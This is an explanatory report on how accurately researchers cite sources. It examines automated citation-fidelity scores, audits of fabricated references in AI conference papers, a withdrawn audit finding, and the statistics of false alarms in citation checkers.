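These rules leave out most citations. Kinney and colleagues counted 2.4 billion citation links in the database behind S2ORC, about 180 for every pair that Chen and colleagues scored. The rules exclude works cited in groups, which are common in machine learning, and sentences of the form "Smith et al. (2020) found that...", where authors often describe a finding in the most detail. The excluded citations could be more or less accurate than those scored.

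Some of the remaining sentences may not report a finding. For example, "Language models have attracted wide interest [3]" could pass both filters and would probably get a low score, even if the citation is appropriate.

To identify the findings in each cited paper, Chen and colleagues used a second classifier, which sorts sentences into background, objective, methods, results and conclusions. They kept the results and conclusions, about 30% of all sentences. The classifier was trained on 200,000 abstracts with author-labelled sections from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and reached an F1 of 0.92 on other PubMed abstracts.

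### What the score measures

The third model compares a citing sentence with a finding. Wright, Pei and colleagues built it in *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (2022) to compare research papers with news stories and tweets. People with a degree in a relevant field rated how similar the information in two findings was. The training data contain 3,600 pairs rated this way and 2,400 that a program labelled as obvious matches or mismatches. None of the pairs consists of a citing sentence from one paper and a finding from another.

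The instructions to the raters included examples like these:

| Score | Information in the two findings | First finding | Second finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Completely the same | Too much sugar leads to diabetes | Too much sugar is probably linked to diabetes |
| 4 | Mostly the same | Sugar is linked to diabetes | Too much sugar is associated with the onset of diabetes |
| 3 | Somewhat similar | Too much sugar causes diabetes | Genes may determine who eats too much sugar |
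| 2 | Mostly different | Too much sugar causes diabetes | Sugar is good for your health |
| 1 | Completely different | Too much sugar causes diabetes | Exercise is good for the heart |

The raters judged whether two sentences describe the same finding, not whether one supports the other. If a paper found a probable link between sugar and diabetes, and another cited it as showing that sugar leads to diabetes, an auditor might well record an error, but the raters' instructions call for a 5.

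Changing how general a claim is lowers the score by only one point, even though Chen and colleagues introduce their study with an example of this distortion. In 1980, Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a short letter about addiction among hospital patients who had received opioids. By 2017, other authors had cited it more than 600 times, often as evidence that prescribing opioids was safe, and fewer than 20% of the citing publications mentioned the hospital setting. A citing sentence that omits the setting could still score about 4.

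Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, looked for such changes in pairs that Wright and colleagues' raters had scored above 4. They left out nearly identical pairs and had new raters judge the rest. The type of causal relation changed in 54% of pairs and the level of certainty in 60%, and the news story or tweet was more general than the paper in 49%. In computer science, 43.5% of the reports were more certain than the paper, the highest share among the study's four fields. These percentages are probably too high, because the raters often disagreed (the average kappa was about 0.2) and disagreement alone can make two labels differ. Still, a high score doesn't rule out an exaggerated claim.

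The model also reproduces the ratings imperfectly: its scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the raters' scores on new pairs. Before Wright and colleagues trained it on their ratings, the model was a general tool for comparing sentences and already reached 0.73. The fidelity score may therefore largely reflect the general similarity of two sentences.

### Taking the best match

Authors usually cite a whole paper and don't say which sentence they have in mind. Chen and colleagues therefore compared each citing sentence *c* with every finding *s* in the cited paper and kept the highest score:

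fidelity(*c*) = max over *s* of score(*c*, *s*)

Suppose the citing authors had in mind a sentence that scores 3.2, but another sentence in the cited paper scores 3.7. The recorded fidelity is the maximum, 3.7. It can be higher than the intended sentence's score but never lower, so Chen and colleagues describe it as an upper bound.

This reasoning only works if the intended sentence is among the candidates. If the classifier has labelled it as a method and discarded it, the best remaining match may score lower. The maximum can also be too low when the evidence is spread over several sentences, since each matches only part of the claim.

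Chen and colleagues give examples of a high and a low score. In the high-scoring pair, a review of music and autism says a large survey showed that regular exposure to music and talking before birth might prevent autistic traits. The best match in the source reports that such exposure "is associated with a broad reduction in autistic-like behaviors". The pair scores 4.147.

The cited paper, *Antenatal Training with Music and Maternal Talk Concurrently May Reduce Autistic-Like Behaviors* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2018), surveyed the parents of 34,749 children aged about three, asking how often the mother had played music or talked to the fetus during pregnancy. A survey like this can't show that the music and talking caused any difference in the children's behaviour. But the paper's abstract suggests that the practice might reduce the risk of autistic-like behaviours, so the citing sentence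 fairly reports the paper's conclusion.

The low-scoring sentence is about resting-state fMRI, which scans the brain while a person does nothing in particular. It states that results vary within the same person, perhaps because of the time of day, diet, blood pressure or cognitive load. The best match the program found in the source is that studies use different scanners and methods. This pair scores 2.817, and Chen and colleagues attribute the low score to the two sentences' different focus.

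However, the citation looks accurate. The abstract of the source, *Current Challenges in Translational and Clinical fMRI and Future Directions* (Specht, 2020), states that the fMRI signal varies substantially within subjects, particularly in resting-state studies. It also names blood pressure, diet and time of day as influences that researchers could control. Cognitive load could fall under the psychological effects that Specht discusses later. The program either discarded the relevant sentences or scored them below an irrelevant one, so the citation's fidelity may be higher than its score of 2.817.

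### Why the scores give no error rate

In a random sample of 10,000 pairs, most scores were close to 3.5. Wright and colleagues found that pairs scoring above 3 tend to be about the same finding, so the typical citation probably does match something in its source. But counting every citation below 3 as a miscitation would wrongly flag the fMRI sentence, and could miss a citation that presented a correlation as a cause.

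Chen and colleagues state as a limitation that the scores "do not directly correspond" to miscitations. The score combines differences in topic, generality and accuracy, so a reader can't tell from a low score which of them is responsible. The score may also be low because the citing authors combined the source with other work.

Experts could calibrate the scores by judging a few hundred citations from each part of the scale. This would show what share of citations at each level are wrong, and applying those shares to the full set of scores would give an estimated error rate. Chen and colleagues report test results for the two classifiers, but no comparison of the final scores with experts' verdicts on citations.

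A later version of the measure might separate the kinds of error. According to *Citation Fidelity*, MIDAS's summary of a talk by Chen at the University of Michigan, she hopes that large language models can explain why a citation is unfaithful. They could also produce training examples for a classifier that distinguishes missing caveats, widened scope and factual errors. She considers the language models too expensive to run on every pair.

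### Which citations score higher

Chen and colleagues used a regression to estimate how the score changes with each characteristic of a citation when the others stay the same. The table shows some of their coefficients as concrete comparisons.

| Comparison | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| The authors cite their own work, not someone else's | +0.017 |
| The source is open access | +0.024 |
| The source is in the same field | +0.029 |
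| The source is ten years older | −0.07 |
| The highest h-index among the citing authors is 20 points higher | −0.02 |
| The citing paper refers to the source one more time | −0.016 |
| The citing paper is a review, not a conference paper | +0.048 |

The h-index is a measure of seniority. An author with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. When Chen and colleagues looked at first and last authors separately, they found lower scores for papers with senior first authors but no clear relation with the seniority of the last author, who often supervises the work. Papers by medium-sized teams had the highest scores.

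All these differences are small. The characteristics in the regression together explain only 5% of the variation in scores, and scores still typically vary by about 0.26 points after accounting for them. With over 13 million citations, even the difference of 0.003 between environmental science and physics is statistically significant, so significance is little evidence that a difference matters.

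Chen and colleagues think fidelity is higher when authors engage more closely with a source. They treat the result for self-citations as a check on the measure, since authors know their own work best. That's plausible, but authors also reuse their own phrases, and researchers in the same field share a vocabulary. Terms also change over time, which could lower the scores of older sources. A model that scores similar wording higher would produce the same pattern even if all these authors had read their sources equally carefully.

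The open-access result has another weakness. Kinney and colleagues describe S2ORC as a collection of open-access full texts, and Chen and colleagues could score a citation only if they had its source's full text. Their comparison therefore probably leaves out most of the papers that are truly hard to obtain. If authors cite those papers least accurately, the real benefit of open access could be larger than 0.024.

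### Computer science

The appendix gives results for computer science as a whole but not for machine learning. Computer science papers scored slightly higher than physics papers and well below those in medicine and biology.

| Field of the citing paper | Score relative to physics |
|---|---|
| Environmental science | −0.003 |
| Physics | 0 |
| Computer science | +0.039 |
| Engineering | +0.116 |
| Psychology | +0.129 |
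| Medicine | +0.231 |
| Biology | +0.245 |

The gap of 0.19 between medicine and computer science is larger than any difference in the previous table. Chen and colleagues suggest that life scientists may engage more closely with the work they cite, while computer scientists publish fast in a field that changes quickly. Conference papers, the main form of publication in machine learning, scored 0.026 lower than journal articles.

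The gap could also come from the tools. The classifier that picks out findings was trained on biomedical abstracts, which typically report a measured effect. Wright and colleagues note that many findings in computer science are new systems, algorithms or methods. Suppose a paper correctly cites the 2017 Transformer paper for a design that uses attention instead of recurrence. The classifier might label the Transformer paper's description of that design as a method and discard it. The program would then compare the claim with sentences about translation accuracy and give the correct citation a low score.

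Wright and colleagues tested the classifier on PubMed abstracts. They also checked 100 conclusions it had extracted from news stories and found that 88 had been extracted correctly. They don't report a test on computer science papers. Their similarity model was less accurate in computer science than in medicine, with correlations with the raters of 0.73 and 0.83. Until someone checks both models on machine learning papers, the lower fidelity scores in computer science are weak evidence that computer scientists cite less carefully.

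### The telephone effect

Chen and colleagues tested whether findings change when authors learn about them from other papers, much as a whispered message changes in the children's game of telephone.

The study compared about 50,000 pairs of papers. The two papers in each pair, C and D, are from the same field and year and cite the same claim from an original paper, A. C also cites an intermediary, B, which cites A, while D cites A without an intermediary. If authors pick up B's version of the claim, C should describe A less faithfully than D does.

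C's score was 0.06 lower on average, which is about a quarter of the typical variation in scores and about the same as the difference for citing a source nine years older. A difference this small couldn't turn a faithful citation into a clear miscitation on its own, but changes could add up if authors repeat the claim many times.

Researchers can cite B without reading it, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, and they can read B without citing it. Both possibilities put some papers in the wrong group, which would normally make the measured effect too small. But C and D may also differ in ways that have nothing to do with reading B. C might be mainly about B's topic and mention A only in passing, or it might deliberately combine the findings of A and B in one sentence. Chen and colleagues matched the papers only by field and year, although their regression shows that scores also vary with seniority,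 self-citation and type of publication.

They also found that C tends to score lower when B does, which they interpret as distortion passing from one paper to the next. But if the program can't find the right evidence in A, as seems to have happened with Specht's article, B and C will both get low scores even if both describe A correctly, and this could also explain the pattern. MIDAS gives a stronger version of the result, in which faithful intermediaries do no harm and unfaithful ones make the distortion worse, but the published paper doesn't report separate results for the two groups. A better test would compare papers that cite the same claim from A through different intermediaries, some accurate and some not, with experts judging the accuracy.

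## Fabricated references at machine learning conferences

The largest counts of fabricated references cover millions of references, but their rates are hard to compare because their definitions of a bad reference differ.

### From 2.2 million references to 739

*GhostCite*, released in February 2026, covers 56,381 papers published between 2020 and 2025. They come from four AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, AAAI and IJCAI) and four computer security conferences. Its program, CiteVerifier, handles each reference in four steps:

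1. A parser extracts the title, authors, venue and year from the PDF.
2. The program looks for the title among references it has already verified, then in DBLP, an index of computer science papers, and then in Google Scholar.
3. If it finds no match, it searches the web.
4. If that fails too, a language model extracts the details again, in case the parser garbled them, and the program repeats the search.

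CiteVerifier accepts a reference if its title has a similarity above 0.9 to a title the program has found. Similarity depends on how many single-character changes would turn one title into the other, so a 60-character title can contain about five wrong characters and still pass. The program ignores the authors, venue and year in this decision.

It flagged 2,530 references, and sixteen research assistants then looked for each of them by hand.

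| Result of the hand review | References | Share of flags |
|---|---|---|
| Real work, found by further searching | 1,301 | 51.4% |
| Website, blog or code repository | 490 | 19.4% |
| Untraceable work | 603 | 23.8% |
| Real work with incorrect details | 136 | 5.4% |

The last two rows make up the 739 invalid references, which appear in 604 papers (1.07%). About seven in ten of the program's flags were false alarms, so counting every flag would have greatly overstated the problem.

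Untraceable references can have causes other than language models. A paper at USENIX Security 2022, held months before ChatGPT's release, cited a paper called *Heimdallr* that does not appear in the proceedings listed in the reference. The most common invalid reference, found in 16 papers, gives the wrong title for a real paper on AugMix, a method for making image classifiers more robust. *GhostCite* traces the error to OpenReview, a website that hosts conference submissions, whose "cite" button returned the wrong title.

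The program also misses some fabricated references because it accepts a real title with an invented author list. The researchers checked 400 of the references it had accepted and found none invalid, but that sample is too small to rule out an error rate of up to about 0.75%, which would mean about 16,000 missed references in the full set.

From 2020 to 2024, between 0.76% and 0.98% of each year's papers had an invalid reference. In 2025 the share rose to 1.61%, or about 235 of 14,607 papers. At the earlier average of 0.89%, there would have been about 130. The researchers suspect that AI agents that can draft whole sections with their references caused the increase, though they acknowledge that the timing doesn't prove it. The rate stayed flat through 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that most of the earlier invalid references had other causes.

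To find out how such references get through, the researchers also surveyed authors and reviewers, and kept 94 responses. Of these respondents, 41.5% said they paste reference entries without checking them. Among the 75 who use AI tools, 13 cite AI-suggested papers without reading them. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 23 don't check references thoroughly, and 24 have never suspected a fake one. About 70% of all respondents strongly support automatic checks at submission.

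People who care about the subject may have been more likely to answer the survey, and people tend to overstate their own diligence. The paper also claims that participants who used AI inserted invalid citations more often than those who did not, but a questionnaire about habits can't show that.

### Five counts compared

Other researchers have checked whether the references in overlapping sets of papers exist. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) ran a program called RefChecker on accepted papers from ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and USENIX Security. *HalluCitation Matters* covers three computational linguistics conferences and their workshops. GPTZero, a company that sells a citation checker, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100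 of the hallucinated references the company found. The largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles.

| Audit | Unit | Definition of an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GhostCite* | Papers at eight AI and security conferences, 2020–2025 | At least one reference that is untraceable or has a badly wrong title | 1.07% |
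| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers, 2025 | At least two references to non-existent works or with very different author lists | About 5% |
| *HalluCitation Matters* | ACL, NAACL and EMNLP papers, 2024–2025 | At least one reference that is untraceable or has two or more key details wrong | 1.65% |
| Shmatko and colleagues | NeurIPS papers, 2025 | At least one reference with errors typical of language models | 1.1% |
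| Zhao and colleagues | References in arXiv preprints, August 2025 | Title that matches no known work, beyond the rate before language models | 0.39% |

Three of the audits include NeurIPS, and their results differ widely. *GhostCite* found an invalid reference in 1.51% of its papers over six years. GPTZero's figure for 2025 is lower, but Shmatko and colleagues say the company found hundreds of bad references and published only the 100 that a person had confirmed. They put the number of affected papers at 51 in one place and 53 in another. Russinovich and colleagues found at least two bad references in about 5% of papers.

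The figure is higher partly because Russinovich and colleagues count wrong author lists, which *GhostCite* does not. For example, one reference on GPTZero's list cites a real paper on WebVoyager, a web-browsing agent, but gives the authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith". CiteVerifier would accept this reference because the title is right.

False alarms could be another reason. Russinovich and colleagues describe their cases as "likely" hallucinated, and RefChecker flagged about half of the valid references in Badalova and Mayr's test. The NeurIPS audit probably had fewer false alarms, because it excluded errors in venue and year and used web searches to recheck unresolved references. It cost about four cents per paper, so conferences could easily afford to repeat it.

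*HalluCitation Matters* reports the steepest rise, from 20 affected papers in 2024 (0.28%) to 275 in 2025 (2.59%). EMNLP, the last of the 2025 conferences, accounted for 154 of the 275. The researchers considered only references that mention arXiv or a computational linguistics venue, and they stopped checking a paper once they had confirmed one fabricated reference, so the true numbers are probably higher. They found a fabricated reference in only 5% of papers with a single flagged reference, compared with 77% of papers with four or more.

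*Testing Our Foundations* found a similar recent increase on a smaller scale in computing education. All 30 hallucinated references it confirmed were in papers from 2025 and 2026.

Hand checks matter because a program's reading errors can easily look like fabricated references. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) withdrew an earlier figure of 17% for AI survey papers because of such errors. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding many errors, but it published its 100 examples in full, so anyone can check them. One team whose paper was listed has since said that the reference was a garbled version of a real one and supplied the correct details.

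### An excess over a baseline

Zhao and colleagues had too many unmatched references to check by hand. They matched titles against two large databases, used a language model to remove non-academic sources, and searched Google Scholar for the rest. Some real works still had no match because the databases don't list them or the program misread their titles.

The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022, then rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues treat the earlier share as the normal error of their method and attribute the increase to language models.

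Suppose the program failed to match 200 of every 100,000 references in 2022 and 590 of every 100,000 in August 2025. The method would use the increase of 390, or 0.39% of all references, as its estimate of how many are fabricated. It cannot identify which of the 590 are fabricated, because the program finds no match for either an obscure technical report or an invented paper.

This works only if ordinary matching errors stayed at their old level. If authors started citing more works that the databases don't cover, the excess would include those works too. However, fields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing also have more excess references (a correlation of 0.44), which is some evidence that language models are responsible for the excess.

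The estimate of 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 combines all four collections. The data end in August, so the total includes an extrapolation of the trends to December. It also reflects biomedicine more than machine learning, because 8,140 of the roughly 12,700 excess references in August were in PubMed Central and 3,353 were in arXiv preprints. However, computer science had one of the higher rates among the fields.

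Zhao and colleagues also found the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references. About 85% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions, so journal review removed few of them.

### Whether these errors matter

In *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, Goldman (2026) quotes in full the NeurIPS board's response to GPTZero's findings. The board argues that even if 1.1% of papers have incorrect references because of language models, "the content of the papers themselves are not necessarily invalidated". It suggests, for example, that authors may have given a model a partial description of a paper and asked for a formatted reference.

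Jessica (2026) disagrees in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Authors cite earlier work partly as evidence for their claims, so Jessica argues that conferences should treat a hallucinated reference like a hallucinated experimental result, even if it was an accident. Machine learning researchers know that language models invent references, so in Jessica's view those who don't check them show that getting the facts right is not a priority. Jessica cares less about whether NeurIPS corrects or retracts the 2025 papers than about how much tolerance for hallucinated references its statement signals to future authors.

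The two sides seem to have different errors in mind. Jessica defines a hallucinated reference as one that an average reader can't trace to the intended paper in a reasonable time. The WebVoyager reference doesn't meet that definition, because anyone who searches for the title will find the paper. The board's defence fits such cases, since the real paper may fully support the claim. But GPTZero's list also includes references to articles in journals that don't exist, which give the reader no evidence.

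In the comments, Gelman accepts that mistakes can enter a paper late without the authors' knowledge, because a copy editor once introduced a major error into the second sentence of one of his most influential papers. But he also asks why authors would include references at all if they don't matter.

Another commenter suggests judging each case by the kind of statement the reference supports, because many citations are a formality. That seems right, since an invented source does far less damage in a background remark than in support of a key assumption. The board is correct that a bad reference doesn't refute a proof or an experiment, but it can't know how much damage the references did without reading the sentences that cite them, and none of the five audits reports this.

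### What conferences require

The conferences' rules are stricter than the board's statement suggests. ICLR treats hallucinated references as a violation of its code of ethics and rejects papers containing them before the review is complete. According to Shmatko and colleagues, NeurIPS policy also makes them grounds for rejecting a paper or revoking its acceptance. The 2026 reviewing guidelines for the NeurIPS evaluations and datasets track hold authors fully responsible for their references, including any written with AI help, and require them to verify their citations.

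ICLR automatically checked references in submissions to its 2026 conference against databases and the web. In *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process*, ICLR (2026) reports many false alarms, such as references in which authors had translated a foreign-language title into English. The organisers therefore rejected a paper for flagged references only after at least three people had reviewed it, and authors could appeal. GPTZero says it is working with ICLR to check future submissions.

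In 2026, ACL rejected over 100 papers that it had already accepted. Software flagged references in the final versions, and senior members of the program committee confirmed that the cited works did not exist. ACL considers fabricated references a violation of its ethics policy, whether a person or a language model wrote them.

*HalluCitation Matters* had recommended a milder approach. Its authors point out that Google Scholar and reference managers sometimes contain fabricated entries, so a bad reference doesn't prove that the citing authors used AI carelessly. They advise against immediate penalties and suggest giving authors tools to check their references before submission. That would probably prevent more errors than rejecting finished papers, although authors have little reason to use the tools if skipping them has no consequences.

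*A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* suggests that conferences put less weight on discussions of related work and accept an archived, AI-assisted literature search instead. This might discourage padded reference lists, but readers would still need to know whether the AI described each paper correctly.

### Real papers cited for the wrong claim

None of the checks described so far would catch a miscitation. For example, all five audits would count Liu and colleagues' misleading reference to Fanelli as valid.

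*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for citation checkers, also contains only existence checks, although its subtitle, *You Cited It, But Did You Read It?*, suggests a test of whether sources support the claims that cite them. Given a reference, a checker has to decide whether a matching work exists and whether the title, authors, link or identifier, venue and year agree with the record. The benchmark counts a reference as "fake" if it has one serious mismatch, even if the work is real. The decision doesn't depend on the citing sentence, so even a perfect score would not show whether the source supports that sentence.

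The benchmark is still useful for judging the existence counts. One test set contains 2,500 references that the researchers deliberately altered and 3,586 correct ones from clean database entries. The other contains 467 faulty and 2,889 correct references from real manuscripts. GPTZero's recall was 72% on both sets, which Shi and colleagues take as evidence that the artificial errors are realistic. But GPTZero wrongly flagged 17% of the correct references in the artificial set and 47% of those from real manuscripts. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none in the artificial set and 48% in the real one. Testing a checker on clean database entries can therefore make it look far more reliable than it would be on real papers.

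Shi and colleagues' own system did best on the real manuscripts, with 95% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. At that rate, a paper with 40 correct references would get two false alarms on average. The researchers also designed the benchmark around their own list of error types, which could favour their system. *HALLMARK* (2026), another benchmark of existence checkers, avoids this problem by leaving its developers' tool out of the ranking.

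Some authors acknowledge the limits of these tools. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), a paper on whether a language model accepts false claims, includes a note that RefChecker found no errors in the paper's first 26 references, but that this doesn't establish that every source supports the claims near it.

Miscitations could easily be a larger problem than fabricated references. *GhostCite* reports 739 invalid references, about 0.03% of all the references it covers. If major quotation errors were only a tenth as common in machine learning as in medicine, where the rate is 8%, miscitations would outnumber those invalid references by more than twenty to one.

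Wrong references to real papers can also waste more of a reader's time than invented ones. One commenter on Gelman's blog prefers invented references because a quick search exposes them, whereas a reader may work through much of a real paper before discovering that it is irrelevant.

Stricter existence checks could turn some fabricated references into miscitations. If a checker flags an invented paper, the authors can find a real one with a similar title and cite it without reading it. Language models with good search tools can make the same substitution before anyone checks. The 13 survey respondents who cite AI-suggested papers without reading them may never produce a fabricated reference, but they don't know whether those papers support their claims.

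## An audit of AI survey papers that withdrew its main finding

*The 17% Gap* (İlter, 2026) reported in January that 17.0% of the citations in 50 recent surveys of language model research led to no existing work. It counted a program's flags without first removing false alarms by hand. In *GhostCite*, which used a similar program, reviewers removed about seven in ten flagged references as false alarms before counting. In November a corrected version of İlter's paper, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, withdrew the 17.0% figure and put the share of fabricated references at about 0.14%.

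### How the program counted phantoms

The program extracted the text from each survey's PDF and searched it for DOIs and arXiv identifiers. It accepted a citation if the identifier worked. Otherwise it looked for the title in Crossref and Semantic Scholar and measured how similar the best match was. It labeled the citation "valid" if the similarity was at least 85%, "sloppy" if it was 50% to 85%, and "phantom" if it was lower. It labeled citations with too few spaces "unknown", because the extraction had probably garbled them.

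The result was 2,259 valid citations, 536 sloppy ones, 1,780 unknown and 939 phantoms, for a total of 5,514.

The paper's own breakdown gave reason to doubt its headline rate of 17.0%. İlter attributed 737 of the 939 phantoms to real papers whose text the extraction had corrupted, 154 to invented identifiers, and only 48, or 0.9% of all citations, to pure invention. Yet he called 17.0% a lower bound, since some of the unknown citations might be phantoms, and suggested the true rate could be 26.7%. İlter also projected that fewer than half of citations would be verifiable after four generations of surveys copying from each other.

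### What the flags really were

A question from a reader, Rafał Wrona, prompted İlter to check the surveys again. This time the program read 9,012 references from the LaTeX files that authors upload to arXiv, where each reference is a separate, clean entry. Because the data from the first version were public, İlter could also trace what had happened to each of the 939 phantoms.

| What the program had flagged | Citations | Share |
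|---|---|---|
| A real work, confirmed automatically | 652 | 69.4% |
| A real work with a faulty identifier, a source such as a web page, or a reference the new program couldn't check | 42 | 4.5% |
| A reference that İlter reviewed and did not find to be fabricated | 37 | 3.9% |
| Text that matches no reference in the source file | 208 | 22.2% |

None of the 939 was a fabricated reference.

The title search had produced 785 of these flags. PDF extraction often drops the spaces between words, and the program then couldn't match the title to the correct record. At least 531 of the 785 were real works, and 188 were stray text rather than references, probably pieces of tables, captions and broken lines. Even among the 48 supposed pure inventions, 13 were confirmed real works and 22 were stray text.

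The other 154 flags came from identifiers that didn't work. In 116 cases, the extraction had removed the space after a DOI, and the program's rule for recognising DOIs included the words that followed. Another 33 identifiers were cut short, and the remaining 5 looked like complete arXiv DOIs. These citations were labelled as confirmed hallucinations in the data, but the code that added the label is missing from the archive.

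The program extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 surveys, so it didn't check 3,079 references, about a third of the total. Nine of the 13 fabricated references that İlter eventually found are in three of those surveys, and none of the program's 939 alarms was for any of the other four.

The first version also got the dates wrong. It described a flat trend over 16 months, but the surveys had all appeared within about four and a half months. İlter also could not reproduce the rates for individual surveys from the archived data. The corrected version withdraws the trend and the projections as well as the 17.0% figure.

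The new rate is 13 in 9,012, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.08% to 0.25%. The true uncertainty is larger because the 13 references are concentrated in a few papers. Most of the 13 combine parts of real references, such as the name of a real method with the wrong authors and an invented title. Two have the correct arXiv identifier of the paper they distort. Other faulty references are less suspicious. One, which İlter didn't count as a fabrication, credits a *Nature* feature to "Jo, A.", apparently because a database had picked up part of the illustrator's name.

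The re-audit has weaknesses too. No second person checked the verdicts on 326 doubtful references, and İlter judged 280 of them from the record the program had found and knowledge of the literature, without a separate search. Four references remain unresolved, but even if all four were fabricated, the rate would be only 0.19%. Like the first version, the re-audit checked only whether the references exist.

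Other existence checkers can make the same errors. Badalova and Mayr list faulty extraction among the main limits of the five tools they tested. A failed search can also look like a missing paper. In a *HALLMARK* experiment with 1,119 references and three databases, flagging a reference when any one database lacked its title wrongly flagged 73% of the valid references. Flagging it only when all three lacked it reduced this to 5%, but recall fell from 84% to 25%. İlter's new program records a failed search as "not checked", which keeps at least some of these cases out of the count.

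### Why precision depends on prevalence

Repairing the extraction would not have been enough, because even an accurate checker produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare.

Suppose a support checker has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and that 10% of 10,000 citations are miscitations. The checker flags 900 of the 1,000 miscitations and 450 of the 9,000 correct citations. That makes 1,350 flags, or 13.5% of all citations, and two thirds of the flags are correct.

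Now suppose only 1% of the citations are miscitations. The checker flags 90 of the 100 miscitations and 495 of the 9,900 correct citations. Only 90 of the 585 flags, about 15%, are right, even though the checker's error rates haven't changed.

In general, for a prevalence *p*, recall *r* and specificity *s*:

flagged share = *rp* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)

precision = *rp* / [*rp* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)]

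The first term of the flagged share is the miscitations that the checker catches, and the second is its false alarms. Precision is the first term divided by the total. For the same checker, the formulas give:

| Prevalence | Flagged share | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 17% (all quotation errors in medicine) | 19.5% | 79% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 67% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 15% |
| 0.14% (İlter's corrected rate for fabrications) | 5.1% | 2.5% |

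The flagged share in the last row is more than thirty times the true rate, so anyone who reported that share as a finding would mostly be reporting the checker's mistakes.

The ratio of right flags to false alarms is easier to calculate by hand:

right flags / false alarms = [*r* / (1 − *s*)] × [*p* / (1 − *p*)]

The first factor is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 for this checker. At a prevalence of 10%, there is one miscitation for every nine correct citations, so there are 18 correct flags for every nine false alarms. At 1%, there are 18 correct flags for every 99 false alarms.

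The first factor doesn't depend on prevalence, so if one checker has higher precision than another on one set of papers, it will also have higher precision on any other set, as long as recall and specificity stay the same. The first factor also explains why a checker with high recall can be the worse choice. At a prevalence of 2%, *HALLMARK* gives a precision of 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which caught 48% of faulty references and wrongly flagged 5% of valid ones. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91% of faulty references but wrongly flagged 15% of valid ones, so its precision would be 11%. Both models worked without a search tool.

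High recall may still be worth the false alarms for authors who check their own reference lists, since they can dismiss each one quickly. At a conference with thousands of submissions, false alarms take up most of the reviewers' time.

### Correcting the flagged share

Medical researchers met this problem long before language models. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how many have the disease, and explained how to adjust it. Their correction follows from the formula for the flagged share, which can also take this form:

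flagged share = (1 − *s*) + *p*(*r* + *s* − 1)

With no miscitations at all, the checker would still flag a share of 1 − *s*. Solving for *p* gives the corrected estimate:

*p* = (flagged share + *s* − 1) / (*r* + *s* − 1)

For the checker above, this is (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.085 / 0.85, which recovers the 10%.

Zhao and colleagues subtracted a baseline in their count of fabricated references. That baseline serves as an estimate of 1 − *s*, so their result corresponds to the numerator of this fraction. They don't divide by the denominator, so the result is somewhat too low if the program misses some fabrications.

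The formula needs an accurate specificity. The table shows the estimates an auditor would get by assuming different specificities when the true value is 95%.

| Assumed specificity | Estimate if the true rate is 10% | Estimate if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 12.1% | 3.3% |
| 96% | 11.0% | 2.2% |
| 95% | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| 94% | 8.9% | −0.2% |
| 93% | 7.8% | −1.4% |

An error of one percentage point in the assumed specificity moves either estimate by a little over a point. That hardly matters at 10%, but at 1% it doubles the estimate or makes it negative. An auditor who gets a negative estimate can at least infer that the assumed specificity is probably too low. Errors in the assumed recall matter much less. With a recall of 80% instead of 90%, the two estimates would be 11.3% and 1.1%.

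Measuring specificity well takes many correct citations. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues apply the formula in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so a 95% interval would run from below zero to nearly 10%. About four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity, which earlier researchers had measured on only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive.

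Borrowing the specificity from another study is also risky. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends Rogan and Gladen's correction for language models that grade other models' answers, and some researchers hope to measure a grader once and reuse the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how this can fail. The correction divides by recall + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one, so small errors become large when this number is near zero. For one grader of biology answers, it was 0.38 when the answers came from one model and 0.09 when they came from another.

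The same could happen with citations. In *HALLMARK*, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of valid references in the main test and 76% in a set of newer papers, most of them too recent to be in its training data. An auditor who measured the model's specificity on older papers and assumed it was the same for newer ones would wrongly conclude that faulty references had risen sharply.

### Screening every citation and hand-checking a sample

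Measuring the checker on the same papers as the audit is safer. *The Cost-Effectiveness of Reclassification Sampling for Prevalence Estimation* describes the usual method in medicine, two-phase sampling, in which researchers give everyone a cheap, imperfect test and then give a subset the accurate one. In *Accuracy of the Whooley questions and the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale*, for example, researchers planned to screen 6,000 pregnant women for depression with a few questions, then interview 400 who screened positive and 200 who screened negative. When fewer women than expected screened positive, they changed both targets to 300.

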